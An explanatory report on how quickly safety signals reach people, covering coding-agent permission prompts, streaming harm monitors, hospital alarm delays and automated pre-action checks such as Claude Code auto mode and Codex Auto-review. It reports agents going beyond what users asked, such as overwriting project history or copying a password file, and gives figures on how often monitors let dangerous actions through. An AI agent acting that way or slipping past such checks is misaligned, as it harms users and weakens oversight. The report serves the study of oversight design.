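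*Grounded Copilot* (2022) reports that some programmers accepted a plausible function name and then looked up whether the function existed. Even those who checked first often did so by "pattern matching", such as glancing at whether the loops and conditions had the expected shape.

A warning that appears just after a programmer accepts a suggestion may still be in time, because accepted code does nothing until someone runs it and the programmer may be about to check it anyway. A rule for coding assistants would have to specify which step counts as acting on the suggestion. Nearly every warning shown just after acceptance is late if that step is pressing the key to accept, but most could be in time if it is running the code or sending it to customers.

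That grace period depends on the programmer going back to check, and newer tools produce far more to check. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) found that developers accepted 74.1% of agents' pull requests (proposed code changes) without modification. This may partly reflect good code, but developers outside a project's core team were also more likely to merge the changes without running checks. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) cites a survey in which less experienced developers reported both the largest productivity gains and the most trouble reviewing agents' output. The people who most need a warning may therefore act soonest, although neither paper measured how quickly they acted.

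Agents also run commands, and a command that deletes files takes effect as soon as it runs. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents about how they handle permission requests. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. For individual kinds of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or outside services.

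Developers who said they reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving actions. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some kind of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Someone can read every line of the finished program and not notice that the agent copied a password file while writing it. The percentages are rough because the developers reported their own habits and the sample was not representative.

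Other users intervene without waiting for a request. As Claude Code users gain experience, they more often approve all actions automatically, but they also interrupt more. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), interruptions rise from 5% of turns to around 9%, where a turn is one stretch of the agent's work. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

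Interrupting an agent works as a safeguard only if people step in fast enough, and the interruption rate doesn't measure their speed. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so a user who looks away for a minute will often come back to find the work done. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). Anthropic's list of common reasons doesn't include stopping a dangerous action. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary, and 34% had intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. So some people catch such commands in time, but neither source reports how many they miss.

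Intervening late probably does little harm in most cases. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its developer service, or about 8,000 in a sample of nearly a million, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic relied on its own model to classify the actions. Users can undo many of the other actions, but an interruption even one second after an irreversible one is too late.

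### Corrections that miss most of the spread

A post on social media reaches many people over hours or days, so a correction can appear before some of them see the post but after others already have. On X, formerly Twitter, users can propose a Community Note that adds context to a misleading post. The note becomes visible once enough raters with differing views find it helpful.

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, estimated what would have happened to posts if no note had appeared. After a note became visible, a post got 46.1% fewer reposts than it otherwise would have. Over the post's whole life, the reduction was only 11.6%. (*Correction for Slaughter et al* (2026) appeared in the journal in March 2026, and these figures come from the authors' version of the same month.)

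These two numbers give an estimate of how late the notes appeared. If a note removes 46.1% of the reposts that come after it, and this amounts to 11.6% of the total, then about a quarter of the reposts were still to come when it appeared (11.6 ÷ 46.1 ≈ 0.25), and roughly three-quarters had already happened. The estimate is rough because notes don't have the same effect on every post.

Notes that appeared between 1 and 12 hours after the post reduced total reposts by 24.9%, while those that took 47 hours or more reduced them by 0.1%. Part of this difference may be because the posts that get quick notes differ from the rest. But that probably doesn't explain most of such a large difference, since a note can't undo reposts that have already happened.

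ISD's *The trust consensus paradox* found a median of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a helpful note. In its sample of widely shared false claims about two hurricanes in 2024, only 10% received a visible note, and those notes took an average of 46 hours to appear. Slaughter and colleagues' estimates suggest that notes this late would have had almost no effect.

AI systems now write some of the notes, but this has barely changed the pace. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports a median time to a verdict of 6.0 hours for notes written by AI and 6.3 hours for those written by people. The slow part seems to be waiting for enough raters to agree. (ISD's figure is longer, possibly because it starts from the post, while a time to verdict may start only when someone submits the note.)

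A signal can work well on the people who see it and still have little effect overall. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* compared engagement with misleading posts before and after X introduced the feature and found no evidence of a significant drop. This is consistent with the results of Slaughter and colleagues, who studied posts that received notes, because many misleading posts never get a note and others get one after most of the reposting is over.

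An answer in a private chat usually has one reader, so a correction either reaches that person in time or doesn't. Averaged over thousands of users, late corrections reduce the overall effect in the same way. A supplier that tests its warning only on people who haven't yet acted is measuring the equivalent of the 46.1%, but its users' actual protection is closer to the 11.6%.

### Do people learn to wait?

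These act times could all change if people learned to wait for a signal, as the US road safety agency hoped drivers would. Many users of coding agents have instead found ways to avoid waiting. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

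People who still see the permission prompts approve 97% of them. Most commands are safe, so a careful person would also approve nearly all of them, and the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. A better test is to show people a command that nobody should approve. Anthropic did this through a research vendor with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

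Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Repetition may well have made them less attentive. But people who click quickly also get through more prompts, so unless the vendor chose at random when the dangerous command appeared, some of the decline may have come from quick clickers making up more of the testers who reached 50 prompts.

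The result also calls for caution because Anthropic used it to support replacing most prompts with its own automated check, and because the testers weren't working on their own projects. People might do better when their own files are at risk. Even so, five out of six testers approved a dangerous command when they had seen few prompts, and fatigue can't explain that. The software developer Simon Willison is wary of Anthropic's claims for the automated check, but agrees that "confirmation fatigue is real".

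Teaching people about the danger may not help much either. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users probably hear about more incidents and also approve more requests. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported less careful approval than others for six of the seven kinds of action. Knowing about incidents is unlikely to make people careless, but if it makes them more careful, the effect was too small to show up in the data.

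The form of the request may matter more. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may be rejecting plans they dislike rather than plans they think are dangerous, but they are reading them. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected the line-by-line changes to their code were less likely to approve four kinds of risky action, including destructive commands. Both results fit the idea that people look more carefully when they have something concrete to judge and haven't already judged many similar requests that day.

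None of these studies varied the delay, so they can't show whether a forced pause of two or three seconds would make people more careful or just more annoyed. They also didn't follow users of a chat assistant for long enough to see whether those users start waiting for late warnings.

Users of a chat assistant are probably less likely to learn to wait than drivers with a backup camera. The camera image appears every time, so a driver who waits always benefits. A warning about a bad answer should be rare. If one answer in a thousand gets a warning and the check takes three seconds, a user who always waits will spend a total of 50 minutes waiting for each warning. Few people would keep that up, and for most questions they would be right not to. When no warning is showing, the user also can't tell whether the answer has passed the check or the check is still running. A visible mark that changes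 when the check finishes would at least let a parent about to give a child medicine by syringe know how long to wait.

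## How soon can an AI system recognise a problem, and what does haste cost?

The latency of a safety signal has four parts:

latency = waiting for evidence + computing + queueing + display

A check needs enough of the answer to judge. It then takes time to compute a verdict, may wait behind other requests for the same machine, and has to display the result to the user. Suppose a model writes 80 tokens a second and a check needs the first 80. If computing takes 10 milliseconds, queueing 50 and display 100, the signal appears 1.16 seconds after the model starts writing. If the check needs all 400 tokens of a long answer, the signal appears after 5.16 seconds. In both cases, a faster classifier could save at most 10 milliseconds.

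### Computing, queueing and display

In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) timed seven versions of StreamGuard, a classifier that gives a new verdict after every token. On a high-end Nvidia chip, each verdict took from 2.4 milliseconds for the smallest version to 9.5 for the largest. The two language models in the comparison took 9.8 and 99.2 milliseconds to write each token, so on average every version finished judging one token before the next was ready. The verdict still comes after the token it judges, so if the system sends each token straight to the user, the classifier can only stop the next one.

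The largest version used 97% of the time available when paired with the faster model, which leaves little room for a busy server. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, where requests arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, the average time from request to verdict is

*s* / (1 − *u*)

where *s* is the average computing time and *u* is the fraction of the time the machine is busy. A check that takes 100 milliseconds to compute takes 200 on average if the machine is busy half the time, but a full second if it is busy 90% of the time. At that load, one request in twenty takes more than three seconds. A supplier can shorten the queue by paying for more machines, so a slow signal may reflect a tight budget and not a limit of the technology. A test on an idle server wouldn't reveal the problem.

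Many of these systems cut off a harmful answer, but an answer that stops mid-sentence may look like a lost connection. A parent who has already seen the dose could act on it without realising that anything was wrong. The software therefore has to display an explanation of why it stopped, and latency includes the time until that explanation appears.

### Judging an unfinished answer

*Full detection* judges an answer only once it is complete. *Kelp* (2025) notes that this either adds a delay or risks showing harmful text before the check has finished. Partial detection can be faster, and a simple way to do it is to rerun a classifier trained on complete answers each time the text grows.

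*From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) compares this shortcut with full detection and with the paper's own Streaming Content Monitor, which is trained from the start to judge unfinished text. The table shows errors for three model sizes, measured in billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

| Size | Full detection: false alarms / misses | Same approach on growing text: false alarms / misses | Streaming Content Monitor: false alarms / misses |
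|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 3.2% / 5.5% | 12.4% / 9.4% | 3.9% / 4.8% |
| 1.5 billion | 1.9% / 1.7% | 20.8% / 1.3% | 2.1% / 2.0% |
| 7 billion | 6.7% / 7.7% | 36.8% / 1.6% | 2.3% / 2.8% |

The shortcut produces many false alarms, probably in part because a classifier that judges an answer 400 times has 400 chances to make a mistake. The Streaming Content Monitor avoids most of these false alarms. It scores each token and stops the answer once a set number of tokens, four in these tests, exceed a threshold. A second component classifies the whole answer during training, which penalises the monitor if that component finds the answer harmful but no single token scores as harmful. This teaches the monitor to connect early words with what tends to follow.

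Li and colleagues summarise performance with F1, a score that combines *precision* (the share of flagged answers that are harmful) with *recall* (the share of harmful answers that the check flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score is the average of separate scores for harmful and harmless answers. The monitor scored between 95.6% and 97.9%, depending on its size, and full detection with the same family of models scored between 92.8% and 98.2%, so it is fair to call them comparable. The largest monitor also beat full detection at its own size, but this is less impressive because that full detector did worse than one about a fifth as large.

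On average, the monitor stopped harmful answers after 18% of their tokens. It caught about half within the first 10% and more than 80% within the first 30%. The harmful answers averaged 416 words, so 18% is roughly 75 words or 100 tokens. At 80 tokens a second, 100 tokens take 1.25 seconds to appear, and a steady reader would have read about five words by then. But the 18% applies only to harmful answers. An answer that has been harmless so far can turn harmful at any point, so the monitor has to follow it to the end before anyone can call it safe.

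### What the 18% figure measures

Li and colleagues trained and tested the monitor on FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 prompts and answers with a label on every token. Most of the labelling was automatic. Three existing moderation tools voted on whether each answer was harmful, a language model marked the harmful sentences, and a program labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in those sentences as harmful. The monitor's score therefore measures how well its output matches labels produced by other software.

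The researchers kept an answer only if its sentence labels were consistent with the vote. They started with more than 43,000 answers and discarded about a third, apparently at this step. The discarded answers were probably the more ambiguous ones, which a monitor in real use would also have to judge.

The early detection may also depend heavily on the prompts, which the monitor reads too. Nearly 99% of the harmful answers in FineHarm responded to harmful prompts, so a rule that flagged every answer to a harmful prompt would catch them before the model had written a word. It would also flag 37% of the harmless answers, many of which are presumably refusals. To improve on this rule, a monitor mainly has to tell whether the model is refusing or complying, which is often clear from the first few words.

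The parent's question about fever medicine is the opposite case, a harmless question that gets a harmful answer. FineHarm contains only 160 such answers, and about 16 of them would be in the test set. The 18% figure is therefore weak evidence about how soon a monitor could catch a wrong dose, which may be much harder to spot early.

Other researchers question whether the monitor stops at the right moment. For *NExT-Guard* (2026), people marked the first harmful token in 300 answers. The Streaming Content Monitor and Qwen3Guard-Stream, a similar tool, both tended to stop before that point, which *NExT-Guard* attributes to overreacting to keywords. An early stop is useful if the monitor has correctly anticipated the harm, and all of these answers did contain harmful text. But overreacting to keywords would also cause false alarms on harmless answers that mention a sensitive subject. *FreoStream*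 (2026) says streaming monitors in general have this problem because they can't read the later text that would show the context. Both papers propose rival systems, so the researchers have some reason to stress the weaknesses of existing ones.

*SentGuard* (2026) judges whole sentences, on the grounds that verdicts on single tokens are unstable. A 20-word sentence takes about 27 tokens, or a third of a second at 80 tokens a second. That seems a short delay when the last word of a sentence can change the meaning of a dose, but for a model that writes 10 tokens a second, the wait is 2.7 seconds.

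### Forecasting a harmful turn

StreamGuard is meant to flag harmful answers earlier by predicting how they will continue. To train it, Kavumba and colleagues took the beginnings of many answers and had four language models continue each one four times. Another classifier scored the 16 completed answers for harm, and StreamGuard learned to predict the average score. It should therefore give an opening a high score if most of its continuations are harmful, even if nothing harmful has appeared yet.

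If training labels mark every beginning of a harmful answer as harmful, a classifier may learn to flag openings such as "The" or "This", which are just as common in harmless answers. Qwen3Guard-Stream avoids this problem by learning to find the point where the text has already become harmful, so by design it gives no advance warning.

Across six collections of harmful and harmless answers, the largest version of StreamGuard had an average F1 of 81.9%, compared with 80.4% for the equivalent version of Qwen3Guard-Stream. The best detector that read the complete answer scored 83.6%, so waiting still helped a little. These scores are well below those of the Streaming Content Monitor, but the monitor was tested on different answers with different labels, so the gap doesn't show which system is better.

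Kavumba and colleagues measured timing on a separate set of 813 harmful answers. StreamGuard caught 92.6% by the end of the first harmful sentence and another 2.5% later, and missed 4.9%. Qwen3Guard-Stream missed 7.9%. StreamGuard's F1 was 97.5%, but the set had no harmless answers, so false alarms were impossible and precision was always 100%. A program that flagged every answer immediately would have scored 100% on both F1 and timing.

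The set is also a poor test of forecasting, because 91% of the answers have the harm in their first sentence, which leaves hardly anything to forecast. "On time" means before the harmful sentence ends, whether or not anyone has already acted on it. This probably matters little with a fast model, but with a slow one a person might already have read the important part by then.

Kavumba and colleagues measured false alarms on harmless answers worded like harmful ones, and StreamGuard flagged 4.5% of them. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, a check with that false alarm rate and a 4.9% miss rate would flag about 46 answers per 1,000, at most one of them harmful. Everyday answers should be easier to judge than the test answers, so the real false alarm rate is probably lower. But even at 1%, about ten of every eleven warnings would be wrong.

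Forecasting would also help the parent little. Most continuations of "For a two-year-old, give" would contain a sensible dose, so the predicted risk should stay low until the wrong number appears. StreamGuard can anticipate harm that follows from the subject or direction of an answer, but an otherwise sound answer can contain a wrong number.

### When the model itself refuses

A model can also refuse without an outside check, either at the first token, after hidden reasoning or midway through the answer. What follows is inferred from the order in which models produce text, not from measurements of refusals.

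A model can refuse at the first token, when it has processed the whole question but written none of the answer, so the user gets nothing harmful to act on. *PGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that can also assess the question before the answer begins, using the model's internal state. Checking this early works well when the request itself is the problem, but it can't catch a mistake the model hasn't made yet.

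Before answering, some models write reasoning that the user doesn't see. A model asked for a child's dose can use this reasoning to work out the dose, find that it depends on the child's weight and refuse to give a figure without knowing the weight. A thousand tokens of reasoning take 12.5 seconds at 80 tokens a second, and during that time, as during a hold, the user has no answer to act on.

A refusal midway through an answer may still be in time. If a parent asks about three medicines and the model gives safe doses for two but declines to give the third, the answer contains nothing harmful. If the model states the third dose and then withdraws it, the refusal is a late warning.

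An answer that opens like a refusal may still comply with the request. Li and colleagues describe one that first said poaching is illegal and damaging, then continued with "However" and offered a guide to it. A monitor that stopped checking after the first disapproving sentence would have missed the harmful part.

An AI agent that stops partway through a task can do more harm than if it had refused at the start or finished the job. For example, if an agent replacing an old folder with a new one deletes the old folder and then refuses to continue, the user has neither. Hidden reasoning before each step helps only if the agent considers the later steps before it takes the first irreversible one.

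### What each extra token buys

The statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to trade speed against error during the Second World War. In his *sequential test*, an inspector examines items one at a time and decides after each whether to accept the batch, reject it or look at another item. For text, the items are tokens, and each adds evidence, measured as the logarithm of how many times more likely the token is in a harmful answer than in a harmless one. The test adds up the evidence and stops when the total reaches an upper limit for "harmful" or a lower limit for "harmless".

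If misses and false alarms should both have the same rate *e*, the limits are approximately plus and minus

ln((1 − *e*) / *e*)

For error rates of 5%, this is ln 19, or about 2.94. If each token adds 0.1 units of evidence on average in the right direction, one might expect the test to take about 29 tokens. But it ends at the wrong limit in 5% of cases, which brings the average down:

average tokens = (1 − 2*e*) × ln((1 − *e*) / *e*) / 0.1

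This gives about 26 tokens for an error rate of 5%, 45 for 1% and 69 for 0.1%. If evidence builds up steadily, cutting the error rate from 5% to 1% takes an extra quarter of a second at 80 tokens a second, and cutting it from 1% to 0.1% takes about 0.3 seconds more.

The number of tokens a check needs varies widely around the average. If the evidence from each token follows a normal distribution, one case in twenty takes more than about 64 tokens at the 5% error rate, usually because the evidence points first one way and then the other. Requiring a verdict on every answer at exactly 26 tokens would raise the error rate to about 13%, because the test could no longer spend less time on easy cases and more on hard ones. A time limit near a check's average can therefore cause many more errors than the average suggests.

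Measurements on AI systems show the same trade-off. When Li and colleagues raised the number of harmful tokens needed to stop an answer from one to ten, precision rose from about 84% to 98%, but recall fell from about 99% to 91%. StreamGuard has the same trade-off, and the balance depends on how its training combines the scores of the 16 continuations.

| Training target | Caught by the end of the harmful sentence | Caught later | Missed | False alarms on difficult harmless answers |
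|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |
| Average score | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Highest score | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |

Training StreamGuard on the highest score rather than the average makes it quicker to flag harm. It catches another 2.5% of harmful answers on time, but its false alarm rate rises by half.

Wald's test assumes that each token provides independent evidence, but neighbouring tokens often repeat the same evidence. It also assumes that the whole answer is either harmful or harmless, but an answer can turn harmful after a long harmless stretch. A monitor therefore can't clear an answer at the lower limit and stop checking, as Wald's inspector can with a batch.

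Evidence can also arrive all at once. In the answer to the parent, the words before the dose give almost no indication of whether it will be right, so accepting more errors wouldn't make an early verdict possible. Waiting for more text after the dose may not help either. The check would need the child's age and a lookup in a drug reference, and the lookup would account for most of the delay.

### Waiting before a hospital alarm

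When a reading crosses a limit, a hospital monitor can similarly sound an alarm immediately or wait to see whether the reading recovers. *Signal processing, human factors, and modelling to support bedside care* (Görges, 2011) reprints a 2009 study of what waiting would achieve. An observer spent 200 hours in the rooms of 22 intensive care patients on ventilators and recorded 1,214 alarms.

Qualified staff acted on 23% of the alarms within five minutes. Another 36% brought no response from anyone qualified to act, and staff ignored or silenced the remaining 41%. Half of the alarms lasted 17 seconds or less. Görges calculated that a 14-second delay would have removed about half of the alarms that led to no action, and a 19-second delay about two-thirds. Combining the longer delay with software that recognised routine care, such as washing a patient or clearing an airway, would have cut these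 alarms from 934 to 274.

An alarm may be true even if nobody acts on it, since the nurse may have been busy with another patient. A delay also holds back useful alarms and silences any that would have ended before the delay was over. *Influence of pulse oximeter settings on the frequency of alarms* (Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman, 1998) examined blood oxygen alarms using recordings from 200 patients after surgery. The standard setting produced 830 true alarms and 705 false ones. A 6-second delay would have cut the total by almost half, and an 18-second delay would have cut it by about 82%, to about 276. Even if all the remaining alarms were true, the 18-second delay would have silenced about 550 of the 830 true alarms.

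Many of those true alarms may have marked brief dips that needed no treatment. Lowering the alarm limit from 90% to 85% oxygen also cut the total number of alarms by 82%, but it removed fewer of the false ones. So the delay filtered out false alarms better than the lower limit did, at least those caused by sensor errors.

Larger and newer datasets show the same pattern. *Multi-parameter vital sign database to assist in alarm optimization* simulated alarms using data from 3,430 patients. With the oxygen limit at 85%, lengthening the delay from 20 to 40 seconds reduced the expected number of alarms from 4.8 to 2.7 per patient per day. Some devices average the readings over a longer period instead of waiting. *Alarms, oxygen saturations, and SpO2 averaging time in the NICU* estimated from data on ten premature babies that longer averaging gave 53% fewer alarms, but it made them last about twice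 as long and masked how severe the episodes were. A 15-second delay gave 67% fewer alarms without smoothing the readings.

Better design can sometimes reduce false alarms without missing real problems. *Adaptive threshold-based alarm strategies for continuous vital signs monitoring* simulated six changes to an existing alarm system. Two detected more complications but produced several times as many alarms, and three reduced alarms but detected fewer complications. The sixth reduced alarms without affecting detection, and the improvement came entirely from changing the lower limit for breathing rate. The Streaming Content Monitor has a similar advantage over repeated full detection, because better training removed false alarms that it would otherwise have had to wait longer to filter out.

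The lengths of the hospital delays don't carry over to chat assistants. Nineteen seconds may be acceptable for a patient whose condition changes over several minutes, but a 400-token answer is complete after five seconds. Pierson (2009), in *Reducing Ineffective and False Alarms in the ICU*, suggests that a delay might be safe in intensive care if alarms for events such as a stopped heart still sounded at once. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be to raise an alert at once if it is about to do something irreversible, even if the evidence is thin, and to wait for better evidence about actions the user can undo.

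### Quick checks that call slower ones

Making a small classifier smaller saves very little time. The smallest version of StreamGuard, with 0.3 billion parameters, takes 2.4 milliseconds per verdict and wrongly flags 11.6% of the difficult harmless answers. A version with one billion parameters, built on the same family of models, takes 3.7 milliseconds and flags 5.2%. The smallest version therefore saves 1.3 milliseconds, which nobody would notice, while raising more than twice as many false alarms, which many users would. The largest version takes 9.5 milliseconds and flags 4.5%, so most of the improvement comes from the first step up in size.

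A monitor that writes out its reasoning before judging is much slower. At 9.8 milliseconds per token, the speed of the faster language model in Kavumba and colleagues' test, 200 tokens of reasoning take about two seconds, roughly 200 times as long as StreamGuard's slowest verdict. But the monitor could use that time to check whether a dose suits the child's age, or whether a command that deletes files is what the user asked for. How much accuracy this adds would depend on the task, and reasoning can also lead the monitor to the wrong conclusion.

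A *cascade* runs a fast check on everything and calls a slower one only when the fast check flags something. *PGuard* supports this arrangement. Its fast check uses the model's internal state to score every token, and a separate reasoning monitor gives the final verdict on flagged content.

Suppose the cheap check takes 10 milliseconds, catches 99% of harmful answers and flags 10% of harmless ones. The slow check takes two seconds, catches 95% of the harmful answers it receives and wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless ones. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, 1,000 answers would give roughly these results:

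| | Cheap check alone | Cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers caught | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| False alarms | 100 | 5 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 1% | 16% |
| Average checking time | 0.01 s | 0.21 s |
| Checking time for an answer that gets a warning | 0.01 s | 2.01 s |

The cascade removes 95% of the false alarms and adds few misses. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because the same misleading words may cause errors in both checks. The bottom two rows of the table matter most for a time limit. A supplier could truthfully report an average of 0.21 seconds because most answers never reach the slow check, but every warning takes at least two seconds. A limit should therefore apply to the cases that produce a signal.

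In a cascade, the slow check receives only the answers that the fast check flags, so it can correct the fast check's false alarms but not its misses. The fast check should therefore flag more answers than it would if used alone, which gives the slow check more work. If one machine handles the slow checks and is busy 45% of the time, the queue formula gives an average of 3.6 seconds per check, including the wait. If the number of flagged answers doubles, the machine is busy 90% of the time and the average rises to 20 seconds. News of a recalled children's medicine could cause such a surge, slowing the warnings just as more parents were asking about it.

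## When should an answer or action wait for the check?

Holding an answer or action until the check finishes keeps people waiting, but it avoids the risk that a warning arrives too late to help. Whether the wait is worth it depends on how long it is, how much harm an early action would do and whether anyone could undo it.

### Holding an answer

A developer can hold the whole answer until it has been checked, release it in checked pieces, or show it immediately and withdraw it if the check flags it. OpenAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA supply software for adding checks to an assistant, and both companies' software holds the whole answer by default. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* also describes showing the text while the check runs, though text that breaks the rules "may briefly appear" before the check flags it. OpenAI recommends this for low-risk uses where speed matters.

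NVIDIA's software can also check an answer in chunks. According to NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer*, chunks of 200 to 256 tokens give the check more context, while chunks of 128 tokens are quicker, but the check may miss a violation split across two of them. Each check also includes some earlier text, 50 tokens by default. If an answer gives a syrup's strength well before those 50 tokens, the check may have to assess the dose without that information.

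A separate setting controls whether the user sees a chunk before or after the check, and NVIDIA's sample configuration shows the chunk first. At 80 tokens a second, a wrong dose at the start of a 200-token chunk is on the screen for about 2.5 seconds before the check starts. If the check flags the chunk, the application receives an error message, and NVIDIA leaves it to the developer to deal with the text the user has already seen. A product could therefore be described as checking every 200 tokens whether or not it holds back each chunk until it has been checked.

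SentGuard checks answers in much smaller chunks, each made of whole sentences. The system hides each finished sentence while it checks the answer so far, and the model writes the next sentence in the meantime. The user therefore stays about one sentence behind the model. *SentGuard* estimates the added delay by replaying answers in a simulation, with an average of 160 tokens in 16 chunks and 36 milliseconds per check. If the model paused for every check, the answer would finish 576 milliseconds late. Because the model keeps writing, the answer finishes only 36 milliseconds late at speeds of up to 160 tokens a second.

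By that measure, a full hold does just as well, since it needs only one check at the end. But someone looking at an empty screen cares more about when the first words appear. The table shows that wait, calculated from the same figures and measured from when the model starts writing.

| Design | First words at 80 tokens/s | First words at 20 tokens/s | What the user can see before the check has read it |
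|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole answer | 2.04 s | 8.04 s | Nothing |
| Release checked sentences | 0.16 s | 0.54 s | Nothing |
| Show at once, withdraw later | 0.01 s | 0.05 s | Everything up to the verdict |

Holding a short answer from a fast model until all of it has been checked delays it by about two seconds, which many people would hardly mind. At the same speed, a 1,000-token answer is delayed by 12.5 seconds, so releasing each sentence once it has been checked looks much more attractive. The simulation assumes that the check never has to queue, so delays would be longer on a busy service.

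Releasing checked sentences protects the user only if the check recognises the harm while it is still holding the harmful sentence, a limit the table doesn't show. SentGuard flagged 90.5% of harmful answers within their first two sentences, averaged over five test collections. A flag at the second sentence comes in time if the harm began there, but too late if the first sentence was harmful, because the user has already seen it. The score counts both cases as successes, so it doesn't show how often a user would have seen harm before the flag. A full hold avoids this problem because the check covers the whole answer before the user sees any of it.

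SentGuard also flagged 7.4% of harmless answers, ranging from 4.5% on one collection to 15.2% on another. When an answer must wait for the check, each false alarm keeps the user from seeing the rest of a good answer.

Releasing an answer in chunks can exactly match holding the whole answer for the check if the rule is simple enough. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) reports this for a narrow text policy that the developer spells out in advance. A ban on naming a recalled product might qualify, but a ban on unsafe doses wouldn't, because the method can't interpret paraphrase or context.

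A hold can also apply only to some users. OpenAI may delay the stream for a user whose requests look like a violation of its policies, run further checks, and show nothing if those checks fail. That makes sense when the danger comes from the person asking, but it wouldn't help the parent, who asks an innocent question and gets a wrong answer. An assistant could instead stream the general advice about fever and hold only the sentence that contains a number and a unit, so that the parent waits only for the dose.

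### Asking a person before an agent acts

The simplest way to make an agent's action wait for a check is a permission prompt. How often the prompt appears depends on what the agent may do without asking. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an example from inside OpenAI. Its coding agent, Codex, works in a *sandbox*, a closed-off area where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands. Out of 10,000 actions, 720 needed to leave the sandbox. With manual approval, each of those would have stopped the agent until someone answered. At ten seconds each, a person would spend two hours answering them.

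Most people don't read that carefully, as Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid testers showed. They also look for ways to stop the prompts. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules cover any Python script, which in practice allows almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of OpenAI's staff did the same with Codex, and add that others turn off the sandbox.

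A hold that stops too many harmless actions can protect people less than one that stops few, because users who switch off the prompts to avoid the annoyance get no hold on the one command that needed it. This loss of protection is a stronger objection than the annoyance itself, which people can put up with.

Prompts also waste the agent's time when nobody is there to answer them. Anthropic acknowledges in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that asking for approval of every action is safe but means that users "can't kick off a large task and walk away". If an agent asks a question at 11 p.m. and the user comes back at 8 a.m., the agent has waited nine hours, even if the command was harmless and the answer took a second.

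### Automated checks before each action

Both companies now offer an automated check in place of most prompts, and Anthropic made it the default on several Claude Code plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes a design in which the agent can read files and edit those in its project without a check, since the user can review the edits through version control (a record of earlier versions). Other actions, such as running shell commands, wait for a classifier unless a narrow rule already allows them. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse can't influence its decision.

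The check has two stages, and the first is a fast filter that errs on the side of blocking. Anthropic tested both stages on its employees' real use, on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, and on artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real) | Overeager actions allowed (52 real) | Data leaks allowed (1,000 artificial) |
|---|---|---|---|
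| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower stage removes about 95% of false alarms but lets through more than twice as many dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

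The same check did better on the planted commands in the test with paid testers. It blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers blocked 143, only 6 of which the check had allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the total to just 943. A distracted person therefore adds almost nothing to the automated check, though a careful one might add a lot. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

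Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the controlled test because a model graded the sessions and users chose their own mode. People doing riskier work may have preferred to approve each step.

Codex's check, which OpenAI calls Auto-review, covers only actions that leave the sandbox. In the example of 10,000 actions, it approved 713 of the 720 it reviewed. After the seven denials, the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. The check also denied 90.3% of artificial cases of overeager behaviour. Comparing this with Anthropic's 83% on real cases can't show which system is better, because the cases differ too much.

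Letting the agent continue after a denial prevents most of the lost work. Suppose an agent needs 200 checked actions for a task and the check wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, independently of one another. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 55%. If each false alarm ended the session, more than half of all harmless tasks of that length would fail. In Claude Code, the agent instead receives the reason for the denial and tries another approach.

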